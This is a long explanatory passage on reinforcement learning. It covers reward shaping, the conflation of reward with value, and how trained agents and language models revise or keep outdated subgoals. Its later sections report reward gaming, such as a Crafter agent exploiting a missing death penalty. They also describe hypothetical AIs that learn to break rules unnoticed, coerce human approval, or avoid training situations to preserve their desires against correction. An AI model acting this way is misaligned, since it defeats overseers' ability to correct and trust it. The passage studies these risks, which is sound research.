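Suppose the agent gets a bonus of 1 each time it sets off with the key. While the chest is full, the key's stored value is 2, with 1 from the bonus and 1 from the chest. After the chest becomes empty, one-step learning passes the correction back along the corridor as usual, and the key's value falls towards 1. It stops there because the agent still gets the bonus, so a value of 1 leaves no error to correct.

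The faster methods don't help either, because learning corrects only predictions of reward, and the bonus is part of the reward itself. After a restart, the agent would relearn a value of 1, and an agent with a perfect model would compute 1 immediately.

The harm depends on the agent's alternatives. If the agent could take the job with a reward of 0.9, it would still choose the key forever and lose 0.9 per episode. With a bonus of 0.5, the key's value falls from 1.5 towards 0.5. With α = 0.1, it drops below 0.9 after 105 trips to the empty chest, instead of 64 without a bonus. A bonus delays the switch if it is smaller than the best alternative's reward and prevents the switch if it is larger.

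A bonus can also cause trouble while the chest is full, because an agent that can put the key down and set off with it again can collect the bonus repeatedly and never open the chest. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a similar example with a bicycle. Each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward and a move back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. After a little over a hundred such pairs, the agent has earned more than it would by riding to the goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

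### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids both problems. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. At every step from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁ and so on up to the end state s_T. The extra rewards add up to

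[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the end state has potential 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the agent starts but not on what it does afterwards. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

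In the corridor, suppose the potential is 1 while the agent carries the key and 0 at the start and end of the episode. With γ = 1, the agent gains 1 for picking up the key and loses 1 when the episode ends. The full trip is worth 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when the chest is full and 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 when it is empty. The agent must lose the 1 even if it still holds the key when the episode ends, because otherwise the potential would become an ordinary bonus.

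The table compares the three ways of storing the key's worth, for a one-step learner with α = 0.1 that can take the job instead.

| How the key's worth is stored | What a full trip is worth, chest full → empty | Empty trips before the agent takes the job |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value | 1 → 0 | 64 |
| Potential of 1 | 1 → 0 | 64 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | 1.5 → 0.5 | 105 |
| Bonus of 1 | 2 → 1 | never takes it |

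Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the reward function, except rescaling all the rewards, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potentials also suit tasks with several subgoals. Klassen describes a grid in which an agent must collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. If a direct trip to the goal takes about t steps, a rough potential after collecting n flags is −t(4.5 − n)/5. Each flag then raises the potential by t/5, although the flags have no reward of their own.

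### Potentials and starting values

The first two rows of the table are the same because potential-based shaping has the same effect as choosing the agent's starting values. Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two agents that learn from the same experiences. One starts with action values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward.

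Suppose the two agents' values have changed by the same amounts so far. At the next step, the first agent's error includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because of the shaping reward. The second agent's error includes the same terms because its discounted value for the next state includes γΦ(s′), and its value for the present state, which is subtracted, includes Φ(s). The errors are equal, so the agents make equal updates, and by induction they do so throughout learning. If the agents choose by comparing the values of the actions in a state, they also behave identically, because Φ(s) adds the same amount to the second agent's value for every action there.

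A potential therefore acts like an initial prediction, which experience can correct. If the designer keeps using the old potential after the chest becomes empty, a new agent whose values start at 0 will behave as if it had started with the old values of 1. It will waste 64 trips before taking the job. The designer can also revise the potential during learning. *Reward Shaping* credits Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending the result to potentials that vary over time.

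A bad potential can still slow learning. Wiewiora notes that when starting values are too low, an agent may take exponentially long to find a goal for the first time.

### Pseudo-rewards for skills

Hierarchical reinforcement learning uses both kinds of storage at once. A higher level chooses among skills, such as "fetch the key", and a lower level carries them out. The lower level learns each skill from a pseudo-reward, a reward for reaching the skill's subgoal regardless of the reward the environment gives. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) describe this as a special case of giving an agent internal rewards in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*.

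Suppose the higher level uses one skill to fetch the key and then another to carry it to the chest and open the chest. When the chest becomes empty, the correction has to pass back through two choices instead of ten steps. With α = 0.1, the value of choosing "fetch the key" falls below 0.9 after only six trips, and the agent takes the job.

The change in reward has made the agent use the skill less often, but it hasn't changed the skill itself. The skill still receives its pseudo-reward for reaching the key, and the key is still there, so the skill's predictions are still correct. If the higher level chooses the skill again, the lower level will head for the key exactly as before.

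This separation is often useful because the agent doesn't have to relearn how to fetch keys if the chest fills up again. Zheng and colleagues note that hierarchical agents typically do worse on early tasks, while the higher level is learning, and better on later ones. But the agent stops fetching keys only because the higher level can predict that the chest is empty and has a better option.

Some systems combine external reward with a reward for progress towards subgoals. In FeUdal Networks, which Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced in 2017, a module called the Manager sets goals and learns from external reward. A second module, the Worker, learns from both external reward and its progress towards those goals, so a change in external reward can also affect the Worker directly.

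### Conflating reward with value

A reward function learned from human choices can contain bonuses like those a designer adds by hand, except that nobody intended them and the designer may not know they are there. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how much harm such bonuses can do.

They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. The value of a state, V*, is then the total amount by which later rewards exceed the best possible average, if the agent starts there and acts as well as possible. Let r be the true reward and r̂ the proxy that the agent maximises instead. The proxy conflates reward and value if

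c r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, any k, and some β above 0 and at most 1. Multiplying every reward by c or adding k to it makes no difference to which policy is best. The number β is the degree of conflation. At β = 1, the proxy is simply the value function.

Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability ε at each step, and then enters the instrumental goal.
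- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. The agent always returns from it to the common state.

The best policy is to keep moving. One round takes 1/ε steps in the common state on average plus one step in each of the other two, and earns M − 1. The average reward is therefore

(M − 1) / (1/ε + 2) = ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

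The worst policy is to stay at the instrumental goal forever, for an average of −1. The theorem is that, for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that is best under the proxy ends up with this average if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, for instance, the best average reward is 0.97. The instrumental goal is one step from a reward of 100, so its value is about 97 higher than the common state's. A proxy with β = 0.03 takes 3% of its weight from value, and 3% of 97 outweighs the penalty of 1. If we shift the proxy so that the common state has a reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of about 1.94 and the terminal goal still has about 100. Under this proxy, the agent earns 1.94 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and only 1.00 by going round, so it stays and gets a true reward of −1 at every step.

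The proof in the longer 2025 version of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives conditions for this outcome, and we can use them to calculate how much conflation it requires.

| M | ε | Degree of conflation above which the agent stays at the instrumental goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 69% |
| 20 | 1/15 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 2% |

When M is large and ε is small, the threshold is roughly ε + 1/M. Slight conflation is therefore disastrous only in certain environments. Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to it: the agent can't visit the highly rewarding states often, and it can visit or stay in a state with high value but poor reward. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition of conflation to be too strict for real reward functions.

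The same values would be harmless if used as a potential. Klassen points out that the value function is an excellent potential because it leaves every state with a remaining value of 0, which makes learning easy. With V* as a potential, the agent gains reward by moving closer to the terminal goal and loses it by moving away, whereas with V* as a reward, it gains reward for being close and can get more by staying where it is.

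### How human choices produce conflation

Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream while her AI assistant watches. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Her choice looks the same either way, but she would welcome a healthier ice cream only in the second case.

A common method of learning rewards shows people two short stretches of behaviour and asks which they prefer. It assumes that if the total rewards of the two stretches differ by x, a person chooses the one with the higher total with probability σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, illustrates the weakness of this assumption with a robot in a grid where only one corner has a reward. If neither stretch reaches that corner, the totals are equal, and the assumption implies that the person is indifferent. But people would prefer the stretch that moves towards the corner.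 The learning method can fit this preference only by giving a reward to the squares along the way.

Marklund and colleagues prove this for an idealised case. They assume that people judge a stretch by its rewards plus the value of its final state, that each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and that data is unlimited. The reward of the shared first state cancels out, so a person chooses next state s over next state s′ with probability σ(V*(s) − V*(s′)). The method models this probability as σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′)). The two probabilities are equal only if r̂(s) − r̂(s′) = V*(s) − V*(s′). If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through others, then r̂ equals V* plus a constant, which is complete conflation. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, this leads to the worst average reward whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer stretches, the method learns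 a mixture of reward and value.

Something like this happened in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that the learned reward was high while the agent climbed, which suggests conflation.

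They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on choices between transcripts of professional therapy. Therapists often begin by asking a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and build up from there. If the learned reward function scores these short exercises highly, the AI could get more reward by repeating them than by curing the patient, because a cured patient would leave. Similarly, if people want a system to shut down and its proxy reward function scores steps towards shutdown highly, the system could get more reward by taking such steps indefinitely than by shutting down.

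One remedy is to model the choices more accurately. Van Roy describes a method that scores each stretch by its rewards plus the value of its final state, and learns separate reward and value functions from the same choices. Any remaining conflation of reward and value could still matter, since in some environments a few percent is enough.

### When the terminal goal loses its reward

The theorems assume that the environment and the true reward never change. If they change, a proxy that was harmless can become harmful.

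Suppose M = 100, ε = 0.01 and the proxy has β = 0.02, just below the threshold. The instrumental goal then has a proxy reward of about 0.96. Going round earns 0.99 per step under the proxy, so the agent behaves as its designers intended. Then the terminal goal loses its reward. The designers detect this and subtract 100 from the terminal goal's proxy reward, but they don't realise that the instrumental goal had a proxy reward of 0.96 only because it led to the terminal goal. Going round now earns about 0.01 per step under the proxy, while staying at the instrumental goal still earns 0.96. The agent therefore moves there and stays, and its true reward averages −1, although it could have averaged 0 by waiting in the common state.

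In this case, detecting the change and correcting the reward that changed made the agent's behaviour worse. The designers would also have had to remove the part of the instrumental goal's reward that came from its old value, which would be difficult if they didn't know the proxy contained it. They could instead collect new choices from people who know about the change and relearn the whole reward function.

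### A second learning loop

The agent's ordinary learning never changes its reward function, but a second learning process can. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, give the agent an internal reward with adjustable parameters θ. The agent plans a few steps ahead to maximise this internal reward. A second loop adjusts θ to increase the external reward, which measures what the designer wants:

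θ ← θ + α(r z − λθ)

Here r is the external reward just received, α is a step size, and z is a fading record of how the agent's recent choices depended on θ. If a choice comes before external reward, the loop changes θ to make that choice more likely. The term λθ slowly pulls every parameter towards 0.

Sorg and colleagues tested this in a small grid where a bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Birds that planned too few steps ahead to reach a distant worm did much better once the second loop could adjust their internal reward. The improvement took up to a few thousand steps. In another test, the bird's model omitted the walls between the corridors, and learning took more than ten times as long.

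The update formula suggests that this loop may have difficulty removing a bonus for the key. If the agent always goes to the empty chest, r is 0 at every step, so r z is 0 too. With λ set to 0, as in Sorg and colleagues' experiments, the bonus would then never change. The agent has to try the job now and then so that the external reward of 0.9 can shift θ away from the key.

Such trials may be very rare. The agents in these experiments chose each action with probability proportional to e^(100Q), where Q is the action's internal score. If the key has an internal reward of 1 and the job has 0.9, an agent that doesn't plan ahead chooses the job about once in 22,000 episodes. With a step size of 0.0005, one of the settings in the experiments, that one choice lowers the key's internal reward by about 0.045. The next such choice comes about 250 episodes later, so most of the delay comes before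 the first correction. A larger λ would shrink the bonus without any trials, but would also shrink internal rewards that are still useful.

Zheng, Oh and Singh extend the idea to neural networks. They train the agent's policy on the sum of internal and external rewards, but they train the internal reward on external reward alone. To adjust the internal reward, they calculate how a small change in it would alter the next policy update, and how that update would alter the external return. The method improved performance in all 15 Atari games they tried. In three of five simulated robot tasks, agents trained on the internal reward alone did about as well as agents trained on both rewards.

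This method can learn when a reward disappears because a second network predicts the external return. The first time the agent finds the chest empty, the return is lower than predicted, and this shortfall lowers the internal reward for the choices that led there. But the prediction is also a stored value. In the Atari version, the agent adds up at most five steps of actual reward before using the prediction, so an empty chest ten steps away can correct the internal reward for a choice only after the network has updated its predictions for states closer to the chest. Once the network predicts no return from the chest, there is no more shortfall, even if the bonus remains.

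The second loop also has to keep running. In the Atari experiments, its step size fell to zero over 50 million steps. If a developer later trained a new policy on the finished internal reward alone, a change in the game's scoring would have no effect on that reward.

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained an internal reward over many lifetimes of hundreds of episodes each. Every lifetime began with an untrained agent, and only the internal reward carried over. In one task, the agent had to pick up a key, which gave no external reward, before it could open any of three boxes. Agents trained on external reward alone never learned to open a box, while those trained on the internal reward explored nearly as well as possible, because that reward reflected the need for a key.

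This internal reward was a neural network that took the agent's whole history as input, including past external rewards, so it could respond to a change without updating its parameters. In another task, two objects swapped rewards every 250 episodes. The internal reward helped agents recover quickly after each swap. It also began to penalise the current best choice a few episodes before each swap, which made the agent less committed to that choice. Such an internal reward could stop favouring the key when the chest turned out to be empty, if earlier lifetimes had included empty chests.

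Even then, behaviour does not change immediately. As the 2019 paper points out, a reward affects behaviour only through learning, when the agent updates its policy. Tracing the internal reward's effect through the thousands of policy updates in a whole lifetime was infeasible, so the researchers traced it through a limited number of updates and used a learned prediction for the rest of the lifetime.

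## What could revise the goals of a trained neural network

In a table of values, a designer can change the key's value by editing one number, but a trained neural network usually has no such number. It has millions or billions of weights, the adjustable numbers that turn its inputs into actions, and its tendency to fetch keys may depend on many of them at once. Training set the weights this way because fetching keys used to lead to reward. What would change the weights once fetching keys no longer leads to reward?

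### Errors as the trigger

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes an agent with a learned model of the world and a learned value function that scores the plans it considers. He calls these scores desires. The agent starts with no desires and acquires them through a simple learning rule, which compares each score with the reward that follows and adjusts the score to shrink the gap. If a plan scored 10 and the reward was −5, the rule might lower the score of whatever parts of the world model were active at the time, without any information about why the reward was low.

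When the reward matches the score, the rule changes nothing. As a result, the first desire that predicts a reward well tends to stay, an effect Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers". Children learn that eating candy predicts a certain reward. As adults they may learn that certain brain signals predict it too, but they don't come to want the signals, because the desire for candy already accounts for the reward and leaves no error. Psychologists call a similar effect blocking.

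The same thing could happen with the key. Suppose an agent scores a situation by adding up weights for its features, and "holding a key" has a weight of 1 because keys have always led to a full chest. Later the agent becomes able to recognise a chest ahead. The weight for "chest ahead" stays at 0, even though the reward comes from the chest, because the key's weight already predicts the whole reward. As long as the chest stays full, training will not shift any weight from the key to the chest.

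### Strategies that others depend on

Another argument is that instrumental strategies crystallize. An agent learns strategies for reaching a few early goals, then learns further strategies that depend on the first ones. Eventually, dropping an early strategy would break the later ones, even if the original reason for it has gone. Similarly, plants could in principle evolve replacements for their chlorophyll genes, but so many later genes rely on them that almost any change would do harm. On this view, means and ends differ only by degree, in how hard they are to replace.

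But using something as a means for a long time is neither necessary nor sufficient for coming to value it as an end. People often work for decades at jobs they never grow to enjoy, and leave when the pay stops. Others love an activity the first time they try it, before it has served any purpose.

Byrnes's account also supplies an objection to the idea that an internalized value lacks a trigger. When the agent carries the key to an empty chest, the reward falls short of the score by 1, and the learning rule goes to work. A means that stops paying produces an error whenever the agent pursues it, so the old preference should survive only if something interrupts the correction. For the correction to work, four conditions have to hold:

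- Training still updates the weights.
- The agent still meets the situation during training.
- The missing reward shows up in what the training process measures.
- The error changes the computation that favours the key, and not just some other part of the network.

### Where the correction can fail

Developers usually stop updating a language model's weights before they release the model. After that, errors can change the weights only if the developers resume training.

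Training may also continue without any keys, and then it produces no errors about them. Even if keys appear, a mistaken preference for them may reduce reward too little for training to correct it. In the ordinary mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an agent that values keys for their own sake still opens the chests, but later than it should, so a few mazes that exposed the mistake were not enough to correct it.

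A more capable agent might avoid the revealing situations on purpose. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, compares this to his own refusal to try cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. An agent that wants something in the distant future has a reason to keep wanting it, because that makes it more likely to get it. Byrnes treats this as a strong default but allows for exceptions, since people often welcome changes in what they want. Avoiding these situations on purpose requires the agent to understand how its training works, which the agents in the mazes almost certainly don't.

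The missing reward must also be detected. A bonus for the key hides the loss, as the previous section showed, and human raters would miss it if they scored each trip without looking inside the chest. Byrnes discusses a human example in which merely thinking of a spider causes strong fear, and the brain may treat that fear as confirmation that the spider warranted it. Thousands of encounters with harmless spiders might then fail to correct the fear. The writer Scott Alexander calls this a trapped prior.

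Finally, an error can correct the prediction without fully correcting the preference. Take the agent with a weight of 1 for "holding a key" and 0 for "chest ahead". At the empty chest, both features are present, so a simple learning rule lowers both weights equally. It stops when they add to 0, with the key at 0.5 and the chest at −0.5. The agent now correctly predicts no reward from the chest, but it still scores holding a key at 0.5 when no chest is in view. More visits to the empty chest can't remove this remaining value, because they no longer produce an error.

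### Training a policy instead of correcting a table

Many neural-network agents don't choose by comparing stored values. Their network outputs a probability for each action, and policy-gradient training adjusts the weights directly:

θ ← θ + α(G − b)∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the weights, G is the return, and b is a baseline, usually predicted by a second network, the critic. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely in state s. The update makes the action more likely if the return exceeds the baseline and less likely if it falls short.

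An agent that stores values in a table takes the job that pays 0.9 as soon as the key's value drops below 0.9, but a policy network has no such threshold. The first empty chests produce an error of −1, which makes the agent slightly less likely to fetch the key. As with the learned internal rewards in the previous section, the errors stop once the critic predicts 0, and the policy can then change only if the agent tries the job.

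A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose the agent fetches the key with probability p and otherwise takes the job, and that p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x is the only adjustable number. The average change in x per episode is then

−α · 0.9 · p(1 − p)

With α = 0.1 and p starting at 0.9, p takes about 150 episodes to fall to one half. If p starts at 0.999, it takes about 11,000, because the agent rarely tries the job. If the job gave no reward either, the average change would be 0. The critic would correctly predict no reward while the agent kept fetching keys.

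Some methods add a small bonus for varied choices, which slowly evens out the probabilities. A real network also uses the same weights in different situations, so training on something else might weaken or strengthen the preference for keys.

### Old goals after new training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to an old preference when training changes. They trained agents in randomly generated 8-by-8 mazes. The agent saw the maze as an image and had to reach an object of a particular colour and shape. Reaching it gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and each step before that gave a reward of −0.1.

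Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal for 3 million steps with PPO, the policy-gradient method described earlier for language models. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. This gave 108 agents, 12 trained in one stage and 96 in two.

To find out what the agents had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put them in mazes with two objects and recorded which one they reached first. They tested 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that were new to the agents, with 100 episodes per pair. They calculated a score for each object from the results, much as chess ratings summarise wins and losses. The agents' choices were consistent enough that scores from three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

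Agents trained in two stages still valued features of their first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't include them. For example, an agent that learned to reach blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, while an agent trained only on red crosses did not. Brown and Young found this pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared them with agents whose training differed only in the feature in question.

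The paper plots this gap without stating its size, but the accuracy of its predictions about the agents' choices gives a measure of it. The predictions covered 298 agents, including some trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. A model that used both training stages correctly predicted the preferred object 87.7% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a version that used only the last stage.

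A stricter test fitted the models only to one-stage agents and then applied them to two-stage agents. The table shows the average prediction error, where lower is better.

| Prediction based on | Error for two-stage agents |
|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.185 |
| The last stage only | 0.264 |
| Random guessing | 0.378 |

Ignoring the first stage therefore loses about 40% of the improvement over guessing. The order of the stages mattered much less. A model that treated both goals as learned at the same time did almost as well as the full model when fitted to all the agents.

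The mathematics of the model suggests why old values persist. Each object's score is the sum of the scores of its features, and training raises the current goal's score until it reaches a fixed level, about 1.43 in the fitted model. If there is no other object in the maze, every update follows the features of the current goal:

change in weights ∝ (1 − τv) · σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) · Sᵀφ

Here v is the goal's score, φ lists its features, and S describes how easily the network learns each feature and confuses it with others. Training stops at v = 1/τ, where τ is a constant.

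Suppose for simplicity that the network learns all features equally easily, never confuses them, and starts with scores of 0. Training on blue diamonds raises the scores for "blue" and "diamond" to about 0.72 each. Training on red crosses then raises "red" and "cross" to the same score without changing the first two, so the agent values blue diamonds and red crosses equally.

If the goals share a feature, the agent would prefer its former goal to its current one. After training on red diamonds, "red" already has a value of 0.72, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.72, which raises "red" to 1.07 and gives "cross" just 0.36. A red diamond then scores 1.79 and a red cross 1.43. Real agents differ because some features, especially crosses, are easier to learn. But Brown and Young found that a shared feature gained value in the second stage and kept the new feature from gaining as much,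 which resembles blocking.

This only indirectly supports the claim that means become ends, because blue diamonds had been a goal themselves, with a reward of 1, and never a step towards something else. The agents also couldn't learn that blue diamonds had become worthless, because none appeared in the second stage. The experiment therefore mostly shows what happens when the situation doesn't recur. When a worthless object is present during training, the model's updates also lower the value of that object's features, in proportion to how often the agent goes for it. A former goal that kept appearing without a reward should therefore lose its value.

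Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, although the many combinations of goals partly make up for this. They suggest that much longer training might weaken the influence of old values.

### Pickaxes without diamonds

A network can also learn that a means has value only under certain conditions. Naderi, Akherati and Chen looked for this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026), using Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gathers materials and makes tools, which it needs for later tasks such as mining a diamond. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements in an episode.

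The researchers froze a PPO agent after 10 billion steps of training and studied its critic. They changed only one part of what the agent could observe and compared the critic's predictions. A fuller inventory usually lowered the predicted value, though it should have raised it if the critic simply assigned value to tools and materials. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs of early and late situations, the late inventory led to a lower prediction than the early one in both situations. The critic appears to use the inventory as a record of rewards the agent has already collected.

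Context affects how the critic values the iron pickaxe, which the agent needs to mine a diamond. Naderi and colleagues took 3,483 moments just before the agent mined its first diamond and removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. In 95.6% of cases, the critic gave the highest value to the version with both present. In a similar test with iron and the stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%.

This is how a well-trained agent should value the key. If the diamond is gone, the critic lowers its prediction immediately, even with frozen weights, because training covered situations with and without diamonds. But in these tests the agent was standing right in front of the diamond, so they don't show whether the critic would revalue a pickaxe many steps away. The critic also only makes predictions, and as the calculation with the job showed, a policy can go on favouring something to which the critic correctly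 assigns no value.

### Language models with fixed weights

A language model in use can revise a subgoal in a similar way through its context, which is the text it is processing (instructions, its own earlier steps and the results of its actions). If this text shows that the chest is empty, the model can reason that the key is no longer needed. This reasoning doesn't change the weights, so a new conversation without that text begins with the same tendencies as before.

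Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a task similar to the one with the key and the chest. The model could see a whole grid and had to reach a goal square. In one version, it needed a key to get through a locked door that blocked the way, while in the others the key was useless.

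| Grid | Picked up the key | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locked door | 100% | 100% |
| No door | 17% | 98.9% |
| Two equally short routes, one with a key | 67.3% | 71.4% |

Without the door, the model usually ignored the key, but 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. In the grid with two routes, it reached the goal 75.5% of the time when there was no key, slightly more often than when there was one. The key clearly attracted the model, but this doesn't prove that the key was a goal in itself, because the instructions explained what keys and doors were, which might have suggested that the key mattered.

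Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether models drop an instrumental task once it has served its purpose. Each model ran a simulated investment fund. Its main goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it was instructed to maximise profits first, as a step towards that goal, until the fund met a target such as $5 billion in assets. It then had to detect that the fund had met the target, return to the main goal and sell its high-emission shares. The researchers set the time of the switch in advance and scored the ten trading quarters after it.

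All four models drifted further from the main goal after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, and only occasionally failed to sell old ones. The models were generally worse at selling old shares than at choosing new ones, so they could follow the main goal in their new purchases while still holding shares from the profit phase.

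The drift may have come from imitation rather than a lasting desire for profit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler text of the same length, the drift mostly shrank. When they replaced the model's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, the drift grew with the number of sentences. They conclude that models tend to repeat patterns in their context, but call the evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. They studied only goals that came from the prompt, so their results provide little evidence about goals that training builds into the weights.

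Later models did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), which reversed the goals so that models first had to minimise emissions and then maximise profits. The newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, consistently recognised when the first phase was over. Most then stayed close to the new goal, although Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more trouble acting on it.

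In another test, these models took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after it should have switched goals. After a first phase of 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten more quarters. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into profitable shares, but they kept the low-emission shares bought under the old goal, despite explicit instructions to use the entire budget, including existing holdings.

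Reasoning at length before acting sometimes helped a model switch to a new goal. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in a model's instructions partway through a run, the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the reasoning version usually switched.

But a model has to use the evidence in its context. *STT-Arena* (2026) tests models on tasks whose conditions change partway through, and finds that they often stick to their original plan, repeating almost the same action instead of checking what has changed. One model kept retrying a blocked route, as an agent might keep walking into the rockfall. Others noticed a failure but misread its cause, for example by treating a legal restriction as a technical fault. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching for information they already have, and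 answer-checking agents that reject correct answers.

### The danger of continued updating

Continuing training would let errors correct a worthless subgoal, but the same errors would also teach the agent to exploit flaws in its reward. Byrnes gives the example of an AI that sometimes breaks a rule in a small way without getting caught. The reward function can't detect the violation, so the AI is still rewarded and gradually learns that breaking rules unnoticed is a good idea. If the reward includes human approval, a sufficiently capable system might even force people to approve.

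The Crafter agent learned to exploit a flaw of this kind. Its reward fell by 0.1 for each point of health it lost, but dying in lava carried no penalty. In 69% of episodes it walked into lava, usually when food, water or energy was running low and it was about to lose health. Naderi and colleagues then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, which stopped this behaviour and also led to more diamonds. Correcting the reward solved the problem here, but people can only correct flaws they have noticed.

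Another option is to stop updating the desires at some point while the agent goes on learning about the world. Byrnes warns that the desires that become permanent would then depend on what the agent happened to learn first, and perhaps even on the random seed. He sees a bigger problem with vague concepts such as "human flourishing", which people would want the AI to pursue. The meaning of such a concept shifts as the agent learns more, and without further updates from the reward, the agent might apply it to new situations in ways nobody intended.

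Byrnes thinks it more promising to stop only some updates. In his account of human compassion, people learn to care about others from direct contact with them, and the brain pauses this learning when nobody is there. That would explain why most people don't learn to betray absent friends, even when they could get away with it. By analogy, a training process could keep correcting the value of keys while protecting a habit of honesty. He doesn't offer a way to do this. Developers would have to know which habits to protect, but in training, a useless key and an honest admission of a mistake can both appear only as lost reward.
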